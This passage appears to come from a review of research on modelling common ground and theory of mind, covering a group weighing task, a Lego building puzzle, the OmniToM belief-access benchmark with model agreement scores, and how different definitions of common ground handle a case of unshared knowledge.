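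1. **Questions:** The group hasn't settled the claim and has no evidence about it. At the start, this list includes every possible weight for every block.
2. **Evidence:** Somebody has made a statement that supports the claim.
3. **Facts:** Somebody has then accepted it.

In one exchange, a participant puts the red and blue blocks on the scale and says they look fairly equal. Another replies "yeah, I suppose", and the claim that they weigh the same is then treated as a fact. When the first participant says that both weigh 10 grams, the second replies "wait, let's see", so this claim stays in the evidence list.

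The third participant doesn't speak in this exchange, but the equality still becomes a fact because the rules require only one person's acceptance, even though the definition requires everyone's. That may be harmless when three people are looking at the same scale, but it would hide a disagreement if the third person was unconvinced and kept quiet. Khebour and colleagues suggest keeping separate lists for each speaker in future.

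They trained a network on nine groups and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for all ten groups. This is a better test of generalisation than the published ones on TBD and BOSS, because the people are new, although the puzzle is the same. The score is the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which measures how much two lists overlap:

overlap = 2 × (items in both lists) / (items in the first + items in the second)

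If the group has accepted four facts and the system lists six, three of them correctly, the overlap is 6/10, or 0.6.

Averaged over the ten groups, the overlap was 0.89 for facts and evidence combined but 0.43 for facts alone. The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks because the system took the content of each claim from human annotations and had to decide only whether a remark stated, accepted or doubted something. It often confused statements with acceptances. When the system used only the words, the average for facts fell to 0.30, so tone of voice, gestures and actions probably helped. But the results varied greatly between groups, and the whole dataset contains just 61 acceptances and 15 doubts.

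*TRACE* (2025) turns this approach into a real-time system for the same weighing task. It combines speech, colour video and depth measurements, and researchers can swap its modules.

*Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder puzzle, in which people don't all see the same evidence. Groups of four built a structure from large Lego bricks. Three "directors" each had a picture of a different side of the structure, and only the fourth person, the builder, could touch the bricks. The directors had to combine their views by talking and gesturing.

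Here, a claim counts as common ground between any two or more people who accept it at the same time. The rules infer acceptance from what people see, do and say. If someone doubts a claim, the rules remove that person from the group that shares it.

Zhu, Bradford and colleagues gave three language-model systems written annotations of each group's speech, gestures and actions, and asked them to list the common ground. Across nine groups, the best average overlap with the list the rules produced was 0.29 per turn and 0.36 for the whole conversation. The models were small or from 2025, so newer ones might do better.

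The low overlap is hard to interpret because the rules may be a poor standard for judging the models' lists. The researchers treat the structure on the table as the best observable evidence of what the group has agreed. By the end, the structure implied by the rules' list had an average overlap of 0.37 with the real one, while one small model, Qwen3-4B, reached 0.67 when it predicted the structure directly from the annotations.

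Two of the systems matched the rules perfectly on a tenth group, which failed the task. The participants were so confused that they had little or no common ground, so very short or empty lists were enough. Recognising a lack of common ground is useful, but much easier than working out what a successful group has agreed.

### Private, shared and public beliefs

Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, separate the depth of a belief from how widely people share it. They took 895 short stories from an earlier test and broke them into 22,343 facts and beliefs. Each has a label for its order, from 0 for a fact about the world to 3, and another for who has access to it:

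- **Private:** The belief is internal or unshared, even if the event it concerns is public.
- **Shared:** Some of the characters hold it mutually, because they talked about it, saw it together or are obviously aware of each other's knowledge.
- **Public:** It is common ground among all the relevant characters.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the labels used for scoring, after matching 94.4% of human labels on 21 separate stories. The table shows the percentage of the time that five other models agreed with it.

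| Model | Order | Access, all | Private | Shared | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.2 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 78.2 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.6 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 51.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5 | 95.2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 47.2 | 71.9 |
| Mistral-Large | 97.3 | 74.1 | 89.8 | 14.6 | 72.6 |
| Mistral-Small | 95.1 | 74.6 | 91.1 | 9.9 | 72.3 |

Mistral-Small has the highest overall score for access of the ten models tested, but it identifies only a tenth of the shared beliefs. Missing the rest has little effect on its score because shared beliefs make up less than 6% of the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro identifies 78% of them but has one of the lower overall scores. As with TBD's rare changes in belief, overall accuracy doesn't show how well a model handles the most relevant cases.

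The high scores for order are also less informative than they look, because the models receive each belief already written out, and a phrase such as "Bob believes Alice thinks" largely reveals the order. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to extract the beliefs from a story, its F1 score was 78.5% for facts about the world but 54.9% for beliefs of order two and above.

Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every ordinary question about a story correctly while attributing knowledge of an event to a character who was absent. This is good evidence that a model can give correct answers and still be wrong about who knows what. The access scores are less certain because they depend on Claude's judgement about a distinction that other models find difficult.

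### When both people know but neither knows the other does

Suppose the man and the woman have each looked in the backpack while the other was out of the room. Both know the apple is there, but neither knows that the other does, so its location is not common ground. Three of the definitions treat this case differently:

| Definition of common ground | Result in this case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
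| A slot that annotators label, as in TBD | Empty, which is correct | That both people know, unless a program also compares m1 and m2 |
| A vector built from two modules' memories, as in MToMnet | May contain information about the apple from both memories | That they never shared the experience |
| A list of claims everyone has accepted, as in the weighing task | Empty, which is correct | That either person knows about the apple |

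The slot comes closest to the ordinary meaning of common ground, because the annotators can see that the two people never looked at the apple together. But the annotators have to make the hardest judgement, and a program has to learn it from their examples. MToMnet can also learn to give the right label, whatever its vector contains.

The list is correctly empty here only because nobody has spoken. It would still be empty if the two had looked at the apple together and smiled, even though the apple's location would then be common ground. The Lego puzzle's rules, by contrast, would wrongly make the apple's location common ground here, because they count seeing as believing and need only two people to accept a claim.

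OmniToM's "private" label fits this case, but it would also fit if only one of them knew. MindCraft's result would depend on the question. If one player were asked whether they knew where the apple was, and the other whether their partner knew, the answers would probably differ, correctly indicating no common ground. If both were asked where the apple was, their answers would match, wrongly indicating common ground.

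Speech can quickly make the apple's location common ground, for example if the woman mentions it and the man says "I know". The list of accepted claims would record his reply as an acceptance, just as it would if he had learned the location from her.
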